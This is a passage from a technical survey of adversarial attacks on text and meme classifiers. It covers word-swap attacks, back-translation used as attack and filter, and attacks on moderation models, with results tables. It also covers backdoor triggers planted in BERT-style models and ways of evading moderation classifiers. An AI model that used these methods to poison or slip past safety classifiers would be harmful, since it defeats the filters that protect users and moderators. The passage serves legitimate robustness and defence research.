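| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% / 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% / 7.4% | 18.5% / 12.4% | 60 / 16 |
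| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% / 7.9% | 15.2% / 8.8% | 78 / 19 |

BERT-Attack usually lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler did, with fewer changes and far fewer queries. On Yelp it changed about six words in an average review. As with DeepWordBug, choosing the right words to change was essential. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler replace the same share of words at random, BERT's accuracy on AG's News fell only to 80.8%.

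The results depend heavily on settings. By Li and colleagues' figures, BERT-Attack has a success rate of about 89% on AG's News. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, let it change at most a quarter of the words and measured 62%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 30% in their comparison with Charmer. Their altered texts were much more similar to the originals than Li and colleagues' were, with an average score of 0.93 against 0.63, so stricter filtering probably explains much of the difference.

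The limit on how many words an attack can change matters just as much. On SST-2, Hou and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded 15% of the time when it could change up to 5% of the words, 43% with a limit of 10%, and 83% with a limit of 25%.

### Testing whether the meaning survives

Jin and colleagues checked their attack by having two people label 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered SNLI pairs. Their labels matched those for the originals 92% of the time on the reviews and 85% on SNLI. Li and colleagues used three judges to check theirs. The judges' accuracy fell from 91% on original IMDB reviews to 85% on altered ones, and from 90% to 70% on MNLI. Inference is more sensitive to small changes of wording. Jin and colleagues point out that "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid, but "a girl is running" does not.

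Morris and colleagues ran a larger check, using 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten crowd workers saw each original text beside its altered version and rated whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below 4 ("agree"). Jin and colleagues had asked whether the two texts were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that this wording makes an attack look better than it is, because sentences that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things.

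Some of TextFooler's changes were drastic, such as turning a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In half of its attacks, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. They set its limits using further surveys to find the similarity scores at which people generally agreed that the meaning was unchanged. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the original word and its replacement, compared with TextFooler's minimum of 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues, or 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues. They also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the two sentences and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error.

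| Dataset | Meaning: TextFooler | Meaning: TFAdjusted | Success: TextFooler | Success: TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the word-similarity rule had the largest effect, raising TFAdjusted's success rate on film-review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence-similarity rule raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

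The "hardly memorable" sentence comes from ten attempts that Morris and colleagues picked at random. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten sentences. TFAdjusted succeeded on one, by changing "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", and found no acceptable swap for "hardly memorable".

### Asking 378 people

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to judge texts altered by nine word-level attacks. The attacks changed film and business reviews of up to 50 words to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant saw five altered and five original texts in random order, but never both versions of the same text. Participants labelled each text positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then compared four other altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 to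 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

The table shows four of the nine attacks. BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, take their candidates from masked language models.

| Texts | Labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
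| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

People mislabelled 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points of error. TextFooler's texts were not significantly harder to label than the originals, while people labelled BAE's and CLARE's texts only slightly more accurately than chance. CLARE hides a word before predicting its replacement, so this result is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument for leaving the word visible. However, BERT-Attack preserved the label less often than TextFooler did.

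Changing more words made texts look more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether people labelled them correctly. BERT-Attack's small number of changes is therefore weak evidence that its texts are valid.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that 56.5% of TextGrad's attacks change the meaning of the sentence, and attribute the figure to Hou and colleagues. But in the human evaluation in *TextGrad*, which Hou and colleagues call preliminary, annotators labelled each sentence positive or negative and did not judge whether its meaning had changed. An attack counted as valid if their label matched the original one. If the 56.5% comes from that evaluation, it is the share of sentences whose label changed, and annotators chose the opposite sentiment more often than the original one. None of the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested did that badly. The figure is also specific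 to TextGrad, so it can't be used to estimate how often word swaps in general change meaning.

### What stricter checks can rescue

A defender of word-level attacks can argue for filtering out bad examples instead of abandoning the method. TFAdjusted supports this argument. Its success rate was only 5–15%, but human judges found that its texts kept their meaning on average, so most of these successes probably exposed real errors by BERT. One of them replaced "film" with "films".

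Strict filters also discard useful examples. In a lukewarm review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". The phrase is absurd, but the review is still lukewarm, so a classifier that now labels it positive is wrong. This helps explain how TextFooler's texts could score poorly on preserving meaning while people still labelled them almost as accurately as the originals. The true share of valid attacks is probably well above TFAdjusted's success rate for sentiment, but it may be closer to that rate for inference, where small changes of meaning often change the label.

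Having people check the labels after the attack would keep such examples and remove those whose sentiment changed. Morris and colleagues paid six cents for each judgement of meaning, so ten judgements per text cost 60 cents. That is affordable for a test set, but not for the hundreds of candidates an attack tries.

Some attacks also have to convince a human reader. A phishing email full of odd synonyms may get past a filter but fail to deceive its recipient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ask researchers to state which situation an attack is meant for.

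### Training on swapped words

Adversarial training with swapped words has produced mixed results. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT's training texts with TextFooler and retrained the model on the original and altered texts. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. When Morris and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with five models per training set, they found no significant improvement. Results varied so much between training runs that Jin and colleagues' gain could have been due to chance. Training on TextFooler's examples also slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered text, while training on TFAdjusted's did not. This may be because some of TextFooler's swaps change the correct label, so the model learns wrong answers from them.

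Hou and colleagues had more success by generating new attacks throughout training. These are BERT's accuracies on SST-2:

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 6.0% |
| With TextFooler | 88.2% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| With TextGrad | 80.4% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 50.6% |

Each kind of training helped most against the attack it used. Training with TextGrad gave broader protection but lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points.

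### Evolutionary search

TextFooler and BERT-Attack change one word at a time and never revise earlier changes. An evolutionary search keeps many altered versions of a text and combines the best ones, so it can find swaps that work only together. Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's search with an evolutionary one from 2018 under identical rules. With TextFooler's loose rules, the evolutionary search raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% but needed about 40 times as many queries. With TFAdjusted's strict rules, it raised the rate from 10.6% to 12.0% and needed about 160 times as many.

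*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduced a newer version called GAversary. It stores each altered text as a list of replacements and favours lists that bring the classifier closest to a wrong answer. It combines two lists by copying each replacement with a probability of one half, then adds a new replacement at a random position. To choose the new word, it finds words whose embeddings suit the four words on either side and picks the one that harms the classifier most. GAversary requires the classifier's scores, not just its labels.

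Singh and colleagues attacked BERT and two older word-level networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM. Accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 76.8% to 5.8% for WordCNN, from 77.9% to 7.0% for WordLSTM and from 84.2% to 19.5% for BERT. The attack was much weaker on AG's News, where it lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%.

GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews more than BAE did, which left it at 36.5%. But GAversary also changed 21% of the words, compared with BAE's 14%, and set no minimum similarity and no grammar rule, so looser rules may account for part of its advantage. One of its successful attacks changed "cascade over the screen" to "cascade over per screen". Singh and colleagues measured similarity afterwards and got an average of 0.84 for GAversary and 0.85 for BAE, but they did not ask people to label the texts. Matching BAE's similarity is little evidence that the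 original labels still fit, because participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study could barely label BAE's texts better than by guessing.

### Attacking with only the label

Many online services return a label without a confidence score. TextFooler's ranking doesn't work on these services, because deleting a word reveals nothing unless the label changes. Some label-only attacks instead replace enough words to make the classifier fail, then restore as many of the original words as they can while keeping the label wrong.

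*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) found that different label-only attacks succeed on different texts, and that running several in turn succeeds on more of them. It used an evolutionary search on 100 film-review sentences to choose among the 210 possible sequences of three attacks drawn from seven, favouring sequences that succeeded often while changing few words. The selected sequence starts with HQAAttack, which refines a text that already fools the classifier. VIWHard comes next and uses a separate local model to estimate which words matter, followed by TextHacker, which learns from the edits that have changed the label so far. Each attack starts again from the original text, and the three share a limit of 1,000 queries.

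Chen and colleagues used this sequence unchanged on other datasets and classifiers, including Qwen2.5, a language model Alibaba released in 2024. The table shows the sequence's success rates. The Yahoo dataset contains questions sorted into ten topics.

| Classifier | SST-2 | AG's News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 52.3% | 60.3% | 79.8% | 85.2% |
| WordLSTM | 38.7% | 42.5% | 66.1% | 89.3% |
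| DistilBERT | 44.8% | 36.8% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5, no extra training | 48.7% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | 42.0% | 41.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% |

On DistilBERT, the sequence beat HQAAttack alone by only 1 to 6 points, so most of its success there did not depend on combining attacks. The success rates are lower than TextFooler's in 2019, but OASIS had less information and could change at most 10% of the words, so it couldn't change a sentence of fewer than ten words.

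OASIS checks validity automatically, by enforcing the 10% limit and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. Chen and colleagues report no human check, and some of their own examples passed despite awkward or ungrammatical wording. One altered review that OASIS accepted as a success begins "coldly are now two signs", which isn't grammatical, though a reader would still recognise the review as negative because it later says that the director's first film "sucked up all he has to give". Another accepted review contains the phrase "smoothly speaking".

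## Back-translation as a perturbation and as a filter

Swapping single words often leaves a sentence ungrammatical, because the words around the replacement stay the same. Back-translation, also called round-trip translation, rewords the whole sentence. A translation system translates it into another language, called the pivot, and then back. Most sentences have several acceptable translations in each direction, so the result usually has different wording but much the same meaning. Researchers use back-translation to test classifiers, to attack them and to clean up texts that someone else has altered.

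### How a round trip changes a sentence

Suppose a film review says, "Despite a slow start, I can't recommend this quietly funny film enough." A good French translation would use "je ne saurais trop recommander", a set phrase for strong praise. Translating this back into English might give "I cannot recommend this subtly funny film highly enough, despite its slow start." The two parts of the sentence have swapped places and "quietly" has become "subtly", but the review is still favourable.

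A weaker system might write "je ne peux pas recommander", which leaves out "enough". The English then becomes "Despite a slow start, I cannot recommend this quietly funny film", and the correct label changes to negative. The second translation can't restore "enough", because nothing in the French corresponds to it.

The choice of pivot language and translation model affects how often such losses happen. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had two small open language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, and measured how many of the resulting statements the original supported. On news articles, accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. In one Thai example, the story of a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs was still recognisable after two round trips, but after ten the text described a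 bus that "received a $50,000 fine".

The effect of back-translation also depends on how the translation model picks words. It can always choose the most probable next word or sometimes pick less likely ones, which gives more varied paraphrases. Mohamed and colleagues found that with almost no randomness in this choice, accuracy dropped slightly over the first two round trips through French and then held steady. With the most randomness they tried, it kept falling.

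Plain back-translation mostly changes words. In an example from *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018), translating a sentence into Czech and back replaced "frailty" with "weakness" and "ruthlessness" with "recklessness" but kept the order of the sentence. These changes altered a sentiment classifier's prediction.

### A single paraphrase as a test

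The simplest robustness test back-translates each text once and compares accuracy before and after. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, ran this test on BERT, translating into French and back. They studied backdoors, in which an attacker alters training data so that a trigger, such as a rare word, later produces a chosen label. On text without the trigger, their backdoored classifiers were as accurate as ordinary ones.

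| Dataset | Original text | Translated text | Translated text, after training on translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.3% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| MNLI | 84.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| Enron | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.7% |

The loss of almost 9 points on SST-2 includes mistakes by the classifier and sentences whose sentiment the translation changed, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Training on translated text recovered part of the loss on every dataset, so unfamiliar wording was probably one cause. The translation system was designed to produce varied paraphrases, and one that varied the wording less might lower accuracy less.

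### Searching among paraphrases

An attacker can generate many paraphrases and keep one that fools the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, did this with French and Portuguese as pivots. They scored each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x by

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)),

where P(x′|x) is the probability that translating x out and back gives x′. This probability alone is a poor measure of quality, because a sentence with many good paraphrases divides its probability among them. Dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes scores more comparable. Crowd workers' judgements set the minimum score at 0.0008, so a paraphrase could pass even if it was 1,250 times less likely than the original sentence.

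The search tries paraphrases until the model's answer changes or the score falls below the minimum. It needs only the model's answers, not its confidence scores. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a sentiment classifier and on a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures, using 100 items that each model had handled correctly. At least ten people rated how close each adversarial paraphrase was in meaning to the original, and a paraphrase counted as valid if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

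The adversarial paraphrase with the highest translation score was valid in 26% of trials for sentiment and 36% for questions about pictures. When people chose the best of the top five, these figures rose to 33% and 45%, so the score sometimes ranked an invalid paraphrase above a valid one.

Ribeiro and colleagues then turned individual paraphrases into replacement rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" makes the model answer wrongly, possible rules include "What" → "Which" and "What color" → "Which color". The first is too general, since it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The method discards a rule if fewer than 90% of the rewrites it produces pass the translation-score threshold. From the remaining rules, it repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new errors, giving more weight to closer paraphrases.

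Single rules had small effects. Replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of the sentiment classifier's correct answers, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4%. The change in tense alters the meaning slightly but usually not the sentiment.

Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing then reviewed 20 rules per task and kept those they considered valid, up to a limit of ten. Together, the rules they kept changed 10.9% of correct sentiment answers and 14.2% of correct picture answers. Rules the same people wrote changed only 3.3% and 3.0%. The automatic check was not enough for picture questions, where the reviewers accepted fewer than 9 of the 20 rules and rejected ones such as "on" → "in". They accepted about 17 of the 20 sentiment rules.

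Retraining on texts altered by the most widely accepted rules removed most of the errors those rules caused. The test sentences were ones the original model had answered correctly before the rules altered them. On the altered versions, retraining cut the error rate from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment and from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed.

### Controlling the sentence structure

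Translation-based paraphrases tend to keep the structure of the original, so they miss errors that appear only when the sentence is rearranged. Iyyer and colleagues built the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) to rearrange sentences. They started with more than 50 million pairs, each containing an English sentence and an English translation of its Czech counterpart. They used a parser to label the grammatical structure of the sentences, then trained SCPN to rewrite one sentence of a pair as the other, given the structure of the target.

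The user supplies a sentence and a template, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a subject and a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full grammatical structure, and a second rewrites the sentence to fit it. With this template, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The meaning stayed the same, but the sentiment classifier misclassified the new version.

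Iyyer and colleagues compared SCPN paraphrases, generated from ten random templates per sentence, with the ten most probable back-translations through Czech. They counted a sentence as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. Three people then labelled each of 100 adversarial paraphrases from each method. In SICK, a set of simple sentence pairs for an inference task, they paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair.

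| Dataset and method | Broken | Valid | Broken after retraining on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| SST-2, SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| SICK, back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |
| SICK, SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of the real failure rate on SST-2, which is 32% of sentences for SCPN and 14% for back-translation. Some paraphrases may appear invalid only because people mislabelled them, as they sometimes do with unaltered texts.

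Researchers still use SCPN. In experiments described in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), it rewrote training texts into a rare sentence structure that served as a backdoor trigger. SCPN can destroy a text's meaning. In an example from *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), it changed "he seems to want both, but succeeds in making neither" to "as he seems to want, he's in trying and changing".

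### Why selection makes an attack

If one paraphrase in 40 fools a classifier, testing one paraphrase per text barely lowers its accuracy. But an attacker who tries ten independent paraphrases of each text succeeds on 1 − (39/40)¹⁰ ≈ 22% of the texts, close to the 20% that Iyyer and colleagues measured for back-translation. Real paraphrases of the same sentence resemble each other and often succeed or fail together, so a single paraphrase probably fooled their classifier more often than one time in 40.

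Selecting paraphrases that change the classifier's answer also favours bad paraphrases. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 paraphrases change the correct label and the classifier gives the new label each time, while 25 of the other 950 cause a mistake. The attacker finds 75 changed answers, but 50 of them are correct. Two thirds of the selected paraphrases are therefore invalid, compared with 5% of all the paraphrases. People need to check the selected examples, because checking a random sample of back-translations would make the attack look far more valid than it is.

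### Undoing other attacks

A service can defend its classifier by translating each incoming text into another language and back before classifying it. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, tested this on adversarial film reviews that fooled BERT. The attacks used to create them were TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug, BAE, PWWS (which takes synonyms from a dictionary) and an older word-swapping attack. On average, more than 66% of the reviews stopped fooling BERT after back-translation through at least one of Spanish, German and French. TextFooler's examples stopped working most often and BAE's least often.

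A service that uses only one language would do worse. About 51% of TextFooler's examples still worked after back-translation through any one of the three. The service could instead flag every review whose label changes in at least one language, but that would also flag some clean reviews, and Bhandari and Chen give no figures for those.

They also showed that an attacker can adapt by adding translation to the search of an existing attack. Their method, NMT-Text-Attack, back-translates each candidate text through the chosen languages, discards those the classifier then labels correctly, and applies the original attack's other rules to the rest. Every successful example therefore still fools the classifier after back-translation by the system used in the search.

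This extra requirement reduced the number of successes. The modified versions of TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS succeeded 60–75% as often as the originals did without a filter. They also changed more of each film review:

| Attack | Words changed: original | Words changed: modified | Similarity: original | Similarity: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 16.1% | 19.3% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextBugger | 5.2% | 11.8% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
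| PWWS | 11.6% | 15.2% | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Similarity, again measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, hardly changed. These scores should be treated with caution because several published rows are identical for film reviews and Yelp reviews, which suggests a copying error. The scores are also weak evidence of validity, since one of the PWWS examples changed "awful" to "awesome".

The examples' resistance to back-translation partly carried over to languages the search had not used. When TextFooler's search included back-translation through two of the three languages, 67–74% of its examples still worked after back-translation through the third, compared with about 51% for the original attack.

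### Which edits survive translation

TextFooler changed "Exceptionally well acted" to "Exceptionally opportune acted", which BERT labelled negative. Back-translation turned this into "exceptionally timely performed", which BERT labelled positive again. Several English words can share one translation, and when translating back into English, the system tends to choose a common word that suits the context. An attack often depends on one particular odd word, so replacing that word can undo the attack even if the replacement is also odd.

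Translation systems learn mainly from formal text such as news and Wikipedia, so they also tend to replace or drop rare strings. Gupta and Krishna used the meaningless word "cf" as a backdoor trigger for SST-2 and MNLI. The trigger produced the attacker's label 100% of the time before back-translation through French, but afterwards it produced that label for 42% of the SST-2 sentences and 22% of the MNLI pairs.

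Back-translation doesn't always remove misspellings. In one of Bhandari and Chen's examples, it left TextBugger's "ban ana" and "w eek" unchanged but altered the surrounding text enough to correct the label. Belinkov and Bisk found that typos can also confuse translation systems. When that happens, the filter adds new errors.

Back-translation tends to make wording more formal, which creates another weakness when it is used as a filter. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes a backdoor triggered by the formal style of back-translated text. If a classifier had this backdoor, the filter could activate it on ordinary inputs.

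### The cost on clean text

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, tested a filter in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o paraphrased, summarised and back-translated each text. The classifier labelled all three versions, and a vote among the three labels decided the final one. The classifier was BERT for SST-2 and RoBERTa, a similar model with improved training, for AG's News.

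| Attack | SST-2: no filter | SST-2: filter | AG's News: no filter | AG's News: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 92.1% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| DeepWordBug | 15.5% | 89.5% | 32.9% | 87.4% |
| TextBugger | 27.4% | 88.8% | 43.0% | 88.1% |
| PWWS | 12.3% | 82.0% | 41.5% | 90.3% |
| TextFooler | 4.7% | 79.1% | 17.3% | 86.3% |

The filter did much better than ATINTER, a model from *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) that learns to rewrite altered texts. With ATINTER, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.2% on SST-2 and 74.4% on AG's News. The vote's accuracy doesn't show how much back-translation contributed, but on AG's News each of the three kinds of rewriting raised accuracy above 75% by itself. Summarising worked best overall.

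On SST-2, the vote avoided the large loss on clean text that Gupta and Krishna saw with a single French translation. On AG's News, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on clean articles and raised it by 69 points on articles altered by TextFooler. If fewer than about 3% of incoming articles were attacks of this kind, the filter would cause more errors than it prevented. A service might still use it if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

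These attacks targeted the classifier without its filter. An attacker who knows about the filter could include it in the search, as NMT-Text-Attack does, so the accuracies in the table probably overstate how well the filter protects against such an attacker.

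## Attacks on the text of hateful memes and news posts

Filters that reword incoming text protect only classifiers that read text alone. Much abusive material spreads as memes, pictures with a few words on them, and the words may be harmless by themselves. For example, "Time to take out the rubbish" is harmless above a photograph of bins but insulting above a photograph of refugees. A moderation system therefore has to process both the words and the picture, which gives an attacker two inputs to alter.

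*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks on images with attacks on text, using Hateful Memes, a set of 10,000 labelled memes from Facebook. In the test set, 483 memes have the same words as a meme with the opposite label, so a model can't label both correctly from the words alone.

### Character edits on six meme classifiers

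Even before the attacks, the six classifiers were only 58.8% to 63.2% accurate, on a test set where guessing gives 50%. Three used grid features, which come from an image network that developers train together with the rest of the classifier. The other three used region features, for which an object detector finds the objects in the picture and produces a vector for each. Developers usually use a public detector unchanged, so an attacker can download the same one.

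The text attacks altered the transcript that the classifier received but did not change the picture. They inserted emojis and typos, split words, and replaced letters with random ones or with characters that look like letters in decorative fonts. Some attackers made these edits at random. Others used a beam search like HotFlip's, but ranked small random edits by querying a model instead of computing a gradient.

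Attackers also had different levels of access. Those with full access could query the target, while those with only the training data trained a similar classifier and searched for edits that fooled it. The table gives the share of originally correct labels that each attack flipped.

| What the attacker has | Text edits | Image changes |
|---|---|---|
| No expertise, light random changes | 9–15% | 5–8% |
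| No expertise, heavy random changes | 25–30% | – |
| Public image classifiers | – | 12–17% |
| The training data | 16–19% | 44% (grid features) |
| The public object detector | – | 45% (region features) |
| Full access | 25–30% | 98% (grid), at least 24% (region) |

Light random edits and guided edits had the same maximum edit distance, so the rise from 9–15% to 16–19% comes from the guidance. Heavy random edits had no limit and left the text unreadable. Evtimov and colleagues include them only as an upper bound, since an unreadable meme no longer conveys its message. They required the other attacks to preserve meaning but report no test with human readers.

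### Why image changes did more damage

The classifiers depended heavily on the text, yet the strongest image attack flipped more than three times as many labels as the strongest text attack. One reason is that garbling the text only removes information, while an image attack with gradients pushes each meme towards the wrong label. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 430 of 500 harmless memes and 180 of 500 hateful ones, for an accuracy of 61%. If it calls every meme with garbled text harmless, only the 180 correct "hateful" labels flip. That is about 30% of its correct answers, even though the classifier is now no better than guessing. The image attack can flip correct "harmless" labels as well.

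The image and text budgets were also very unequal. The attacker could change each of the roughly 150,000 colour values in a 224 × 224 pixel image by up to 0.1, which is a tenth of the range if values run from 0 to 1. The limit on light text edits was 0.07, which is probably a share of the text's length and would then allow about four edits in a 60-character caption. The two budgets can't be made equal on a common scale, because a reader may overlook a faint change to every pixel but will notice a change to every letter.

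Attackers with no expertise did better with text than with images. Light random text edits flipped 9–15% of correct labels, while random image noise flipped only 5–8%. The stronger image attacks therefore owed their advantage to the gradient, which can adjust all the pixels at once, while the text search had to try random edits one by one. A classifier that relies heavily on the text of ordinary memes, and has learned little of value from their pictures, can still react strongly to an unusual pattern in an image.

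Region features made a full-access attack harder, because the detector discards overlapping boxes in a step that has no gradient. Evtimov and colleagues worked around this with an approximate method and expect that stronger ones exist, so 24% is a lower bound. An attacker with access only to the detector reached 45% by altering a meme's picture until the detector's output resembled its output for the picture in the meme's twin, which has the opposite label. This figure covers only the 483 memes with a twin, where the picture decides the correct label, so it probably overstates how well the attack would work on other memes.

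Altering both the picture and the text was even more effective. An attacker with only the training data flipped 73% of the correct labels of ConcatBERT, a classifier that joins BERT's text embedding to grid features. Since ConcatBERT started at 58.8% accuracy, about 16% of all memes kept a correct label. The attack combined separately altered pictures and texts. Neither ConcatBERT nor the next most vulnerable model, at 67%, had stood out when only one input changed. Some memes probably kept their correct labels under either change alone because the other input still supported the right label.

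### Reading the words from the picture

A meme usually arrives as a single image file with no transcript, so the system has to extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text. *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) used Google's commercial OCR service for this step. Blurring the lettering can therefore introduce errors into the text that the classifier receives, because the software may misread the words.

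The researchers tested nine alterations that anyone could make with ordinary image software. Three targeted the text: blurring the lettering, scattering black and white pixels over it, and adding the word "LOVE" in tiny letters at a random place. The other six either altered the whole picture, for example by swapping pixels to make it look jittery, or combined text changes with whole-picture changes.

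The table shows macro-F1 scores on HarMeme, a set of real memes about COVID-19 and US politics. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of items belonging to that label that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. UNITER and VisualBERT process words and image regions together, while the third classifier joins separate text and image features near the end of processing.

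| Alteration | UNITER | VisualBERT | RoBERTa with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (macro-F1) | 78.5 | 75.6 | 73.7 |
| Blurred lettering | −10.0 | −9.4 | −5.1 |
| Noise on lettering | −3.9 | −2.2 | +2.8 |
| "LOVE" added | +1.5 | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| Strong pixel swapping | −27.7 | −28.2 | −25.4 |

The test set has only 354 memes, so the small gains may be due to chance. Blurring lowered performance by at most 1.5 points on Hateful Memes and on MAMI, a set of memes labelled for misogyny, so the 10-point drop doesn't hold for meme classifiers in general.

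Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that image attacks are more severe than text attacks. However, swapping pixels across the whole picture also damages the lettering, and they don't report how many words the OCR software misread. Part of the 28-point loss may therefore come from misread text.

Two defences were tested on UNITER. One was contrastive learning, which trains the model to give similar representations to a meme and an altered copy, with changes such as typos, lookalike characters and blur. The other was adversarial training, which adds small amounts of noise to the embeddings of the text or the image. Averaging the two models' predictions worked best, but it recovered only 3.5 of the roughly 11 points lost to blurring in this experiment on HarMeme. Across all nine alterations, the average gain was 0.9 points on HarMeme and 2.5 on Hateful Memes. The alterations had lowered UNITER's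 score on Hateful Memes by only 0.8 points, so most of the gain there probably reflects a better classifier rather than recovery of lost points. On MAMI, the defence made results worse by 2.3 points on average, perhaps because the images were already of poor quality.

Many newer models read words in pictures without separate OCR software. This can help with misspellings, as the experiments with SeeTok suggested, but only if the model detects the words. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, hid a word in each of more than 4,500 pictures by arranging the scenery, forming letters from objects such as seashells, or darkening parts of the image. Most of the 12 models they tested easily read the same words in black on white. When the scenery formed the word, the best model recognised 2.1%, while four people told to look for hidden words found 95.75%. Training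 on such pictures raised one open model's recognition rate by about 56 points, so at least part of the weakness came from a lack of suitable training examples.

Altered writing also causes moderation errors when it remains visible. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests moderation of Chinese text with altered characters, both as text and as images. Across 12 models, accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, but just 75.7% of originally correct decisions stayed correct, so some wrong decisions must have become right. The models missed more harmful posts and flagged more harmless ones.

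### Adding words instead of corrupting them

An attacker can also use the image as a source for new text. In *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*, Verma and colleagues (2022) appended sentences about the image to a post's original text. They call this a dilution because the original words stay in place but make up a smaller share of the text.

The method takes keywords from the post and adds the names of objects that fill at least a tenth of the picture. A language model then writes text around these words. The model first learns to imitate posts on the topic. Training then adds a small penalty meant to favour text that the classifier gets wrong.

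The classifiers combined BERT's text features with features from an image network. F1 fell from 0.734 to 0.564 on Twitter posts from disasters, sorted into five categories such as damage and rescue work, and from 0.793 to 0.614 on Reddit posts sorted into four emotional categories.

Simpler additions show where the losses came from. These are the F1 scores on the disaster posts:

| Text added to the post | F1 |
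|---|---|
| None | 0.734 |
| Random web address | 0.705 |
| Keywords from text and picture | 0.706 |
| Automatic caption of the picture | 0.666–0.673 |
| Text from GPT-2, trained on similar posts | 0.628 |
| Dilution from picture keywords, no penalty | 0.643 |
| The same, with the penalty | 0.624 |
| Full method, with keywords from the post as well | 0.564 |

Text from GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, caused more than half of the drop in F1 without any search for the classifier's mistakes. The penalty itself lowered F1 by only 0.019. This may be partly because the penalty, as published, raises the probability of a wrong category only for posts that the classifier already gets wrong. The classifiers were therefore mainly vulnerable to added fluent text, which people often write without trying to deceive anyone.

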